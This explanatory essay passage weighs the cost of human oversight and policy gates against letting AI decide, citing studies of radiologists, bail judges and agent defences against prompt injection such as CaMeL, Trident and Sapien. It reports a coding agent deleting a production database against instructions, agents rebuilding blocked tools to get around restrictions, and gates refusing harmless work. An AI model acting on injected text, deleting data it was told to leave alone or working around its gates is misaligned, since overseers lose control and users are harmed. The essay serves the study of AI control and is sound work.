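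Deimen and Szalay (2017) found conditions that reverse the result, so that advice beats delegation. In their model, the expert first chooses what to investigate. An expert who will make the decision studies only what serves their own aims, but one who has to convince a separate decision-maker may study what is useful to both of them, because the decision-maker discounts self-serving advice.

In the last row of the table, the decider sets a limit in advance and lets the expert choose freely below it. For b up to 0.5, a cap of 1 − b reduces the loss to b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.3, the expert can choose anything up to 0.7, and the decider loses 0.054, well below the 0.083 from keeping the decision. The cap is a simple gate, like the rules that limit what a robot's neural network can do. Improving communication between the two helps very little. Blume and colleagues show that random transmission errors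 can make the expert more forthcoming, but at b = 0.1 even the best neutral go-between only reduces the loss from 0.031 to 0.030.

### Unknown aims and catastrophic errors

These results assume that the decider knows b, but nobody can look up b for a neural network. The expected loss from delegating is the average of b², so a small chance of a large bias can account for most of it. Suppose nine models in ten have no bias and the tenth has b = 1. The average bias is still 0.1, but the expected loss from delegating rises from 0.010 to 0.1, which is more than the loss from guessing.

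Uncertainty about b can also make advice more useful. Blume and colleagues describe a result by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the decider doesn't know whether the expert is biased. An unbiased expert can then reveal the exact value of θ when θ is low enough. This is plausible because a biased expert, who wants higher actions, has little reason to report a low number.

Squared losses also understate disasters. Suppose an overdose of more than 0.05 kills the patient, and count a death as an extra loss of 1. An expert with b = 0.1 overdoses every patient by 0.1, so delegating to the expert gives a loss of 1.01. A decider with no information can prescribe 0.05 to everybody, which undertreats most patients but kills none, for an average loss of about 0.29.

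The decider does better here only because a low dose is safe. If errors of more than 0.15 in either direction were fatal, the same expert would never kill anyone, while a decider who always chose 0.5 would kill 70% of patients. The case for keeping a decision is therefore strongest when the person has a safe default, such as admitting the patient or leaving the machine off.

The theory also assumes that the expert chooses its words to influence the decider. But an X-ray classifier reports the same probability whoever reads it, so a doctor could in principle use all of its information. The sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained to make wrong solutions convincing is closer to the economists' expert. With an ordinary classifier, any loss from leaving the decision to a person must come from how the person uses its output.

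### Formal and real authority

A person can hold the right to decide without much control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, the decider has probability E of learning enough to judge the options, and the expert has probability e. An informed decider picks the option they prefer. An uninformed one approves the expert's proposal because it is likely to be better than doing nothing. The expert therefore determines the outcome in a share (1 − E)e of cases. If a doctor can evaluate one recommendation in ten and an AI model offers a recommendation in nine cases out of ten, the AI's recommendation determines the outcome in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, even though the doctor formally makes every decision.

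Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors and urgent decisions. Both are likely when one person has to approve hundreds of an AI agent's actions a day. Like the rule that admits a patient whenever the network's score passes 5%, such a person visibly makes the decision but adds no judgement of their own.

The decider can raise E by working harder, but has less reason to do so when the adviser is usually right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) describes an organisation that can give a decision to an employee or an AI. The AI's choice may fit the organisation's aims better, but the employee learns about the options only if the effort seems worthwhile. An organisation that wants that effort is more likely to leave the employee in charge. It may also spend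 less on making the AI reliable, or adopt one that may be biased.

Improving an AI adviser can make people less alert, so that their approval becomes a formality. If an organisation deliberately uses a less accurate AI to keep people alert, the lost accuracy is also part of the safety tax.

### Good advice rejected, bad advice accepted

A simple calculation separates the ways in which a person's involvement changes accuracy. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right, r the share of right advice that the person replaces with something wrong, and c the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. Then

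accuracy with advice = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)c

and the tax, compared with letting the AI decide alone, is

tax = qr − (1 − q)c

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a doctor changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects half of its wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.81 + 0.05 = 86%, so the safety tax is four percentage points. The share of wrong answers the doctor corrects is five times the share of right answers they spoil, but to break even, that ratio would have to be q ÷ (1 − q), where q is the AI's accuracy. This is 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

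Accepting bad advice doesn't increase this tax, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. It is still a loss when the person would have got the case right unaided. A person who accepts bad advice also fails to provide the protection that justified the arrangement. Average accuracy alone can't show whether a reviewer is careful but makes some mistakes or approves everything.

Having a person read every case also adds delay, whether or not the answer changes. The person takes minutes per case, while a model takes a fraction of a second.

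### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of −0.5 means the combination did worse by half a standard deviation.

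| Results included | Average g for the combination |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The row where the AI alone outperformed people comes closest to the safety tax, because that is when an organisation gives something up by keeping a person in charge. The loss in that row is more than twice the overall average. Where people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their results. The figure for creating content could be due to chance, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

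The combinations did much better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64. A hospital that gives its doctors a good AI adviser can therefore expect them to make better decisions. Those decisions would still be worse than the AI's own if the AI decides better than the doctors do.

In one task that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who know the subject are probably better at telling when to trust the AI.

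These averages make the combination look a little worse than it is, because using the better of two measured scores as the baseline favours whichever side was lucky. The experiments also predate most of today's models, and each figure averages over many different tasks and kinds of participant.

### Radiologists with an AI adviser

An experiment with 227 radiologists helps to explain where the losses come from. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had them diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, received only the image. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions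 have no definitive test.

The AI reached an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' own reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a radiologist who used the AI's advice perfectly would have done better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

The actual radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to its probabilities. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Most of the radiologists had no objection to the AI in principle, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate.

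The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologists had been unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain and when the radiologists had been rightly confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. To see them, it helps to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. In the model that fitted best, a radiologist's odds after seeing the advice were roughly

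new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

The AI's evidence is the AI's odds divided by the odds for an average patient. If a person used independent evidence correctly, both exponents would be 1.

The small exponent on the AI's evidence means that radiologists give the advice too little weight. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, the radiologist's own estimate is 30%, and the AI's is 5%. If the two estimates draw on separate evidence, the radiologist should lower theirs to about 17%. According to the formula, the radiologist lowers it only to 28%.

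The other mistake is to treat the AI's opinion as separate evidence when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist has seen. Suppose the AI's estimate is also 30%, because of the same faint shadow. This adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is well above the 10% average, so the AI's estimate seems to confirm the suspicion, and the formula raises the radiologist's estimate to about 40%. This double counting makes the advice harmful in some cases. A radiologist who underweighted the AI but allowed for the overlap would still gain from its advice.

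Better training might reduce both mistakes, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the gains from correct use would be large. But the radiologists made these mistakes even after reading about the AI's accuracy and studying 50 example cases with its output. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists also differed in how well they used the advice, and 48% did better with the AI than without it.

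### Judges who override a risk score

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. By law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Many see an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges in one large city made better decisions by overriding the algorithm's recommendations.

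The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). A judge might override the algorithm simply because they want to release more people, which is a matter of values, not accuracy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared those decisions with releasing the 80% the algorithm scored as lowest risk.

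The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem with patients who had received hospital care. In this city, though, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges released most of the people at a given risk score, and their records indicate how the rest would have behaved. The researchers studying the court extrapolated from these records to estimate what would happen if it released everyone below each cut-off.

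Judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. The results were similar for missed court dates alone and for new violent crimes alone.

Better and weaker judges treated the facts that the algorithm also used in much the same way, but differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as roughly 12 percentage points, while the better judges showed no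 such drop.

A court could in theory let only its best judges override the score. It would have to identify them by their track records, because they were similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and experience. The one clear difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The adviser in this study was not very opaque. The score used a short list of recorded facts, such as earlier convictions and age at first arrest, and the judges received reports listing those facts. The 2.4 points therefore measure the loss from human discretion, not from distrust of an unreadable model. They also suggest that leaving the decision to a person isn't always the way to keep it legible with the smallest loss. A simple written score that determines the decision can be easier to inspect than a judge, and here the algorithm would have been more accurate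 than most of the judges.

Recommendations also affect judges in ways that have little to do with prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less by being lenient when they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. The algorithm therefore has some authority over the decision even when the judge learns nothing from it.

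Public accountability can instead make people follow an algorithm's advice more often without noticeably improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

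### Dividing the cases

If people use advice badly, an organisation can give each case either to the AI or to an unaided person. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one group of lung findings, using the AI's probability to assign each case. The division that minimised diagnostic errors led to fewer errors than radiologists working alone. It also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with around $10 for an unaided reading, which takes about 2.8 minutes. Seeing the AI's advice, by contrast, made radiologists about 4% slower.

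The share of cases that should go to people depends on how much a mistake costs. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If one costs a great deal, people should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's advice. The AI decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to people.

This division has the same weakness, in reverse, as the hybrid models that send easy cases to a short list of rules. No person sees the cases where the AI is confident, so nobody catches its confident mistakes. If the pneumonia network had been confident that asthmatics were at low risk, they would have gone home without a doctor's review. People could find such mistakes with little effort by occasionally reviewing a random sample of the AI's cases.

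The radiologists' AI dates from 2019, and a newer system might outperform doctors working alone by a wider margin. But that margin wouldn't measure the safety tax, because it wouldn't show how well doctors do with the AI's advice.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of cases correctly and doctors working alone diagnose 50%. Doctors who followed every recommendation would match the AI's accuracy, while those who ignored them all would fall 30 percentage points short. Real doctors' accuracy would depend on which recommendations they overruled. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, the share of its wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected would have to be four times the share of its right ones that they spoiled, just to match the AI alone.

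## What have gates cost language-model agents?

A person can't carefully review hundreds of an agent's actions a day, so some developers put a gate between the language model and its tools. The best gates have reduced the number of tasks agents finish by a few in every hundred, and some have increased it. The reduction is far larger when a design fixes the agent's plan before the agent has read anything. When an email or document determined what needed doing, an agent with one such design finished about a tenth as many tasks as an agent without a gate.

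### How the gate works

A language model acts through tools, functions such as "send email" or "send money". It proposes a call by naming the tool and filling in details such as the recipient and the amount. The gate, a program outside the model, compares the call with a written policy, then runs or refuses the call. A typical rule requires the recipient to be on the company's list of suppliers.

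Many developers enforce a policy only by writing it into the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing guarantees that the model will comply. One coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

An agent may also act on sentences that look like instructions in the text it reads, such as an email from a stranger. Stricter designs use two models to prevent this. A planner chooses the actions without seeing untrusted text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. The reader returns either answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no, or values that the planner can pass on without seeing. In the strictest designs, the planner finishes its plan before the reader opens anything, so untrusted text can't alter the plan.

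### Paying a caterer's invoice

*Trident* (2026) introduces a design of the same name and follows one office task through such a system. Jane, a manager, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The user asks the agent to handle the caterer's requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done.

1. A model writes a policy from the user's request alone. The agent may make one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file, and may write to Jane and to that supplier's contact. A program checks that this stays within limits set by the company's administrator.
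2. The reader fills in a form about the email. The planner learns that there is an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The amount stays sealed.
3. The planner looks up the caterer in the company's records, and the gate takes the account number from there, never from the email.
4. The planner proposes the payment, which fits the policy, and the gate lets it through.

Suppose the caterer is also owed a small fee for damage. The fee would go to the same account and fall well under $5,000, but the policy allows only one payment, so the gate blocks the second until the user approves it. This false denial delays the payment by a few seconds if the user is at their desk, or until morning if the agent is working overnight. The model that wrote the policy couldn't have allowed for the fee, because nobody had opened the email yet.

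### CaMeL and later designs

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Its planner turns the user's request into a short program before reading any data. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and blocks calls that would use untrusted values in forbidden ways.

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. CaMeL finished 77% of them, while an agent without it finished 84%, so the safety tax was seven percentage points. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites these figures. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many tokens.

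The Trident paper reports a much larger loss from its own runs of CaMeL. The table shows its AgentDojo results with GPT-4.1. Progent lets a model write the policy and revise it as results arrive. FIDES labels each piece of data by how far the agent can trust it. The last column assumes that the user approves every request.

| Design | Tasks finished, no attack | Cost per run | Approval requests per attacked run | Attacks that succeeded |
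|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 82.5% | $0.012 | – | 34.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | $0.034 | – | 0.0% |
| Progent | 76.3% | $0.028 | 1.27 | 4.6% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | $0.025 | – | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | $0.026 | 0.65 | 3.1% |
| Trident | 68.0% | $0.119 | 0.55 | 0.1% |

CaMeL lost 40 points here, and also lost 40 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is far more than the published seven points, and the reason is unclear. The models differ, and researchers presenting a rival design may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as its developers did. Trident's own safety tax also varied with the model. It was 14.5 points with GPT-4.1, 7.2 with Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below zero with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

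The researchers also built a harder test, ReplanInject, in which nearly every task resembles the caterer's invoice. GPT-4.1 finished about 86% of these tasks without a gate, 60.7% with Trident and 7.4% with CaMeL. Across 1,215 runs with and without attacks, CaMeL ended 574 by refusing a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data.

Trident's safety tax seems to come more from dividing the work between models than from refusing good actions. The researchers examined 48 failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18, the reader answered wrongly or the planner stopped early. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident keeps sealed.

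Attacks also stop an agent without a gate from finishing its work, so Trident's net cost depends on how common they are. Under attack on ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 finished 20.2% of tasks without a gate and 54.2% with Trident. If a is the share of tasks that contain an attack, the two agents finish equally many when

86 − 66a = 60.7 − 6.5a

which gives a ≈ 0.43. If fewer than 43% of tasks contain an attack, Trident reduces the number finished. Few offices are likely to face attacks that often, so the case for Trident rests on the harm it prevents. On these tasks it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 68.1% to 4.1%.

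### A new policy for each task

A policy written for one task can be strict and still allow what the task requires. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which a model writes such a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then allows payments only to senders and for amounts that appear in last week's list.

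Across four models, agents with Sapien finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without it. On a sample of longer tasks, which involve dozens of steps and hundreds of tools, agents with Sapien finished 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a gate. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo.

A cruder gate, which only allows or forbids each tool for the whole task before the agent starts, did worse on the longer tasks. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list received by email. The crude gate forbade sending email as too risky, and the task failed because the list called for a reply. Sapien left that part of the policy open until the agent had fetched the list, then allowed email only to the list's sender.

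Sapien's low tax comes with less human scrutiny. A model writes each policy just before the agent starts, and the system doesn't rely on anyone reading it. Some rules also depend on another model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. People could read the policy afterwards, but opaque models write it and may make some of the decisions under it.

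### Which useful actions gates refuse

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a gate on 54 harmless operations, such as reading files and editing them in the agent's own workspace. The full system combined the gate with a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files the agent can change. This combined system refused 11 of the 54 operations, or 20.4%. Jing's review found that five of the 11 were read-only operations that the study's simulation of the sandbox had mistaken for changes, which left six false denials, or 11.1%.

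The sandbox caused all six false denials, and the gate blocked no harmless actions. The gate allowed changes in the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the current working folder. Making the two lists of allowed folders match might remove some of the false denials without weakening the policy.

For comparison, Jing gave Claude Opus 5 written instructions and no gate. It failed to approve one of 30 harmless operations (3.3%). Jing cautions that the two samples were not matched, and with so few cases the difference could be chance. The benefit of the full system was much clearer. It cut the success rate of attempts to get around the rules from 98.3% to 7.7%.

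Instructions alone can also block useful work. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its instructions, rejected about 9% of harmless requests. A separate model trained to enforce the policy rejected 6–7%.

Aljumaily and colleagues hypothesized that gates prevent useful work mainly when the policy has no rule covering a legitimate action. Their simulations gave this little support, because agents completed at least 93% of harmless tasks under every defence.

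Individual refusals in other studies fit the hypothesis better. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) replayed the correct sequence of actions for each AgentDojo task through a gate. The gate allowed 91 of the 97 sequences and blocked 88.9% of harmful goals. Five of the six refusals involved inviting a colleague whose address appeared on a web page but not in the user's request or the company directory. The sixth involved a change to a scheduled payment that the user had requested in words the rule didn't recognise. Sapien's failures were similar. One of its policies expected "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

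### How strict to make the gate

*Controlled Autonomy* also varied its gate's risk threshold, using 1,093 harmful requests and 555 harmless ones. A higher threshold makes the gate more permissive.

| Risk threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
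| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

The researchers set the threshold at 75. Lowering it to 60 would block another 8.4% of harmful requests and another 13.9% of harmless ones, but most requests in an office are harmless. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the lower threshold would block about eight more harmful requests and about 1,370 more harmless ones out of every 10,000. It would be worth using only if a harmful request did more than 160 times as much damage as a false denial.

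A policy can be too strict to use. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules that people can read and programs can check for contradictions. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the new gate, which blocked 94–100% of the runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. It also blocked every such run in a set designed to provoke violations, so it barely distinguished ordinary runs from those in the second set.

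The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before any change, so most of those refusals don't mean the agent was about to harm a patient. A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and carrying on, but a recorded one can't. The replay therefore measures how much of the policy the gate covers, not how many tasks an agent would finish.

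Mondl and colleagues also report from field testing that developers tend to disable protections entirely when policies are too narrow, but they give no figures. If this is common, the strictest policies may provide the least protection because developers turn them off.

### What agents do after a refusal

When a gate refuses an action, an office agent usually receives only an error message and has to find another way, unlike a robot with a Simplex fallback. The safety tax therefore depends on how often the gate refuses useful actions and how often the agent recovers.

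On the longer tasks, agents using Sapien got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo's short tasks, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call. The short tasks often consist of a single important action, such as sending one email, so an agent has no alternative when the gate refuses that action. However, only 20 of the 388 runs on these tasks had refusals, and 11 of those 20 failed.

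Weaker agents recover from refusals less often. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on airline and retail customer service, with a language model as the checker. After the checker refused an action, agents finished at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the harder retail cases. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), nobody has independently replicated the study's main finding, that blocking unsafe actions often fails to produce safely completed tasks.

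Coding agents tend to work around refusals, which costs money. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 agents on 89 programming tasks under restrictions like those many companies impose. The agents, which were not told about the limits, could change files in only a few folders, contact only listed websites and use only an ordinary user's privileges. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%.

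The agent based on Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, while the success rate of the one based on GPT-5.6 Luna fell 18 points and its cost rose only 16%. Agents seldom gave up early. On two tasks that the researchers examined closely, almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the restrictions. Leaving them out reduces the loss to between 2.4 and 13.5 points. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions, average success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore predict much of the loss by checking whether its usual procedures work under the new rules. The study did not measure how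 much the restrictions improved safety.

### Gates that increase success

Some gates have a negative tax for language-model agents, as they did for robots and cars. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline's customer-service agent whose tools would carry out any properly formed request. If the agent requested a cancellation that the airline's policy didn't allow, the tool made the cancellation and reported no error. In 78% of the observed failures, the agent left the records wrong and no error was reported.

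With four short rules that check each change against the policy and the customer's records, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat of the experiment produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single run. The safety tax was negative because the benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure. Gates added little in a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden changes.

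Nearly all of the gain came from the rule on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another of the four rules was right only 5% of the time. A good rule can raise the average success rate enough to hide a bad one, so developers need to check each rule separately.

Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar gain with a weak model. Their strictest gate raised the share of harmless tasks the model finished from 50% to 71%, because without a gate it often made calls that nobody had authorised. A stronger model made no such calls and finished 99% of the harmless tasks with or without the gate. The gate cut the share of attacks that succeeded against this stronger model from 86% to 8%.

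### Time and money

Checking a call against a rule takes almost no time or compute. Sapien's ordinary checks take less than a millisecond, and Jing's gate uses no tokens, whereas having a language model judge each action cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

Writing the policy adds time. In the longer tests, tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 spent writing the policy, compared with 548 without a gate. The delay would have been greater if the policy had not also guided the agent, which called its model about 20% fewer times with Sapien on tasks that both versions finished. Short tasks have less room for such savings, and their average time rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model.

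An organisation whose policy rarely changes can pay once to convert it into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) turned an airline's written policy into 10 to 14 rules with 40 calls to a language model. The calls cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model and nothing extra with a model on the researchers' own hardware. The finished rules need no further model calls. When a language model checked each change instead, the running time rose by 74% and the share of tasks finished did not change significantly.

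### Fixed workflows and free agents

In a fixed workflow, a program chooses the steps and the model only fills in the content of each. People can read the order of the steps in advance, although the model's work within each step remains opaque.

In 2024, a legible, fixed workflow solved more software problems than agents that chose their own steps. Agentless, which researchers at the University of Illinois released that year, always finds the faulty code, writes several possible repairs and uses tests to choose one. It fixed 32% of the 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, for about $0.70 each. Later that year it solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's own agent, which let the same model choose its steps, solved 49%.

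Newer models changed this. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini reports that the model solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a fixed workflow, and 61% with tools that let it edit and debug code in repeated steps. The model scored 22 points lower with the fixed workflow, solving over a third fewer problems, probably because developers had begun training models to test their own work and change course, which a fixed sequence of steps leaves little room for. But OpenAI also built the tools and may have suited them to its models, so part of the gap may come from better tools rather than the freedom to choose steps.

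## Do the estimates carry over to agents doing open-ended work?

Most of the measurements come from tasks with a short list of possible answers or a clear test of success. Open-ended tasks have neither. An agent that plans a product launch must devise its own options, and people may still disagree a year later about how well it did. The accuracy figures for interpretable models are therefore a poor guide to such work. The figures for gates are more useful, but the loss depends on how many steps a task takes and how often the agent recovers from a refusal. The most encouraging evidence comes from mathematics, where agents work freely for days and a legible checker decides what counts as proved.

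### What predictions from tables take for granted

Interpretable models do well on tabular data under conditions that open-ended work mostly lacks. One is a fixed set of possible answers. A pneumonia patient either survives or dies, so even a short rule can predict the right outcome. An agent writing a 200-token letter from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^940 possible letters to choose from. An additive model can't write a good letter, but it could score a finished draft, and a rule could block any draft that promises a refund. So in open-ended work, an interpretable model can rarely replace an opaque one, but it can still decide whether the opaque model's output goes through.

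The columns of a table have meaning before any model processes them. Agents read emails, code and screenshots, so results on images and language are a better guide to their work than results on tables. The image and language results range from about 12% more errors, for an image classifier in which only the last step is readable, to at least a hundredfold increase in computation, for small language models with readable circuits.

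Benchmarks also need a known measure of success. TabArena compares every prediction with a recorded outcome. Without recorded outcomes, researchers can't calculate the tax and developers can't tell whether a gate is too strict. *Controlled Autonomy* could set a sensible risk threshold because it used more than 1,600 requests already labelled harmful or harmless. Nobody has such labels for the decisions in a product launch.

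With tabular data, a mistake about one patient doesn't affect the prediction for the next. But an agent's steps build on one another, so one wrong or blocked step can make the whole task fail.

Finally, the argument that many different models perform nearly as well as the best one depends on outcomes being noisy. A proof is either valid or not, so a perfect judge of proofs would make no errors, and simple models would fall much further short of it. But some open-ended work does have noisy outcomes. Which of two advertising campaigns will sell more depends on things nobody can know in advance, so a simple readable score might choose between them about as well as a neural network. An opaque model could then draft the campaigns and a legible component could pick one, with little loss in performance.

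### How small losses add up over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a gate blocks a share b of the steps the task needs, and the agent finds a way around a share r of those blocks. If nothing else goes wrong and the blocks are independent of each other, the chance of finishing is

completion = (1 − b(1 − r))^n

If the gate permanently blocks 1% of needed steps, the agent finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If the agent recovers from nine blocks in ten, it finishes 90% of the time. Recovering at that rate therefore helps as much as cutting the gate's false denials by 90%.

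Agents also make mistakes of their own, and by the same arithmetic, a gate that catches them raises the share of tasks agents finish. An agent that gets 98% of steps right finishes 13% of 100-step tasks. If a gate catches half of the mistakes in time for the agent to fix them, the agent gets 99% of steps right and finishes 37% of the tasks.

A real gate does both. If the agent makes a mistake in a share e of steps and the gate catches a share c of those mistakes, then

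step reliability ≈ 1 − e(1 − c) − b(1 − r)

The gate raises the completion rate whenever ec is greater than b(1 − r). That condition doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a longer task magnifies the gate's effect but can't turn a helpful gate into a harmful one. With e = 2%, c = 50%, b = 1% and r = 90%, step reliability is 98.9%, and the agent finishes about 33% of 100-step tasks, compared with 13% without the gate.

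The results for Sapien, Google's system of task-specific policies, leave the effect on long tasks uncertain. On tasks with dozens of steps, agents finished 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it, or 96% as many. If that loss compounded at a constant rate, agents on tasks ten times as long would finish 63% as many runs with Sapien as without it. But a difference of two runs could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could even be a gain.

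Blocks also tend to cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic. On AgentDojo's short tasks, Sapien's 54 refusals all fell in 20 of the 388 runs. The coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues restricted lost almost no performance on tasks where the usual solution was still allowed, but much more where it wasn't. If a gate blocks 1% of all steps and those steps all fall in 5% of tasks, agents can still finish the other 95%.

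### Proof checkers as deciders

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel checks every step of a finished proof against fixed rules of logic. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the software that helps people write proofs is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject a faulty proof wherever it comes from. An AI model can therefore guess or misunderstand the problem, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computation.

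In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected it to take years to translate Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, the first, into a form a computer could check. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Before an agent tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early.

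The finished proof depends on 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be about 5%. Checking each theorem separately stops mistakes from building up, so the agents could take on a task far longer than any in the experiments with office agents.

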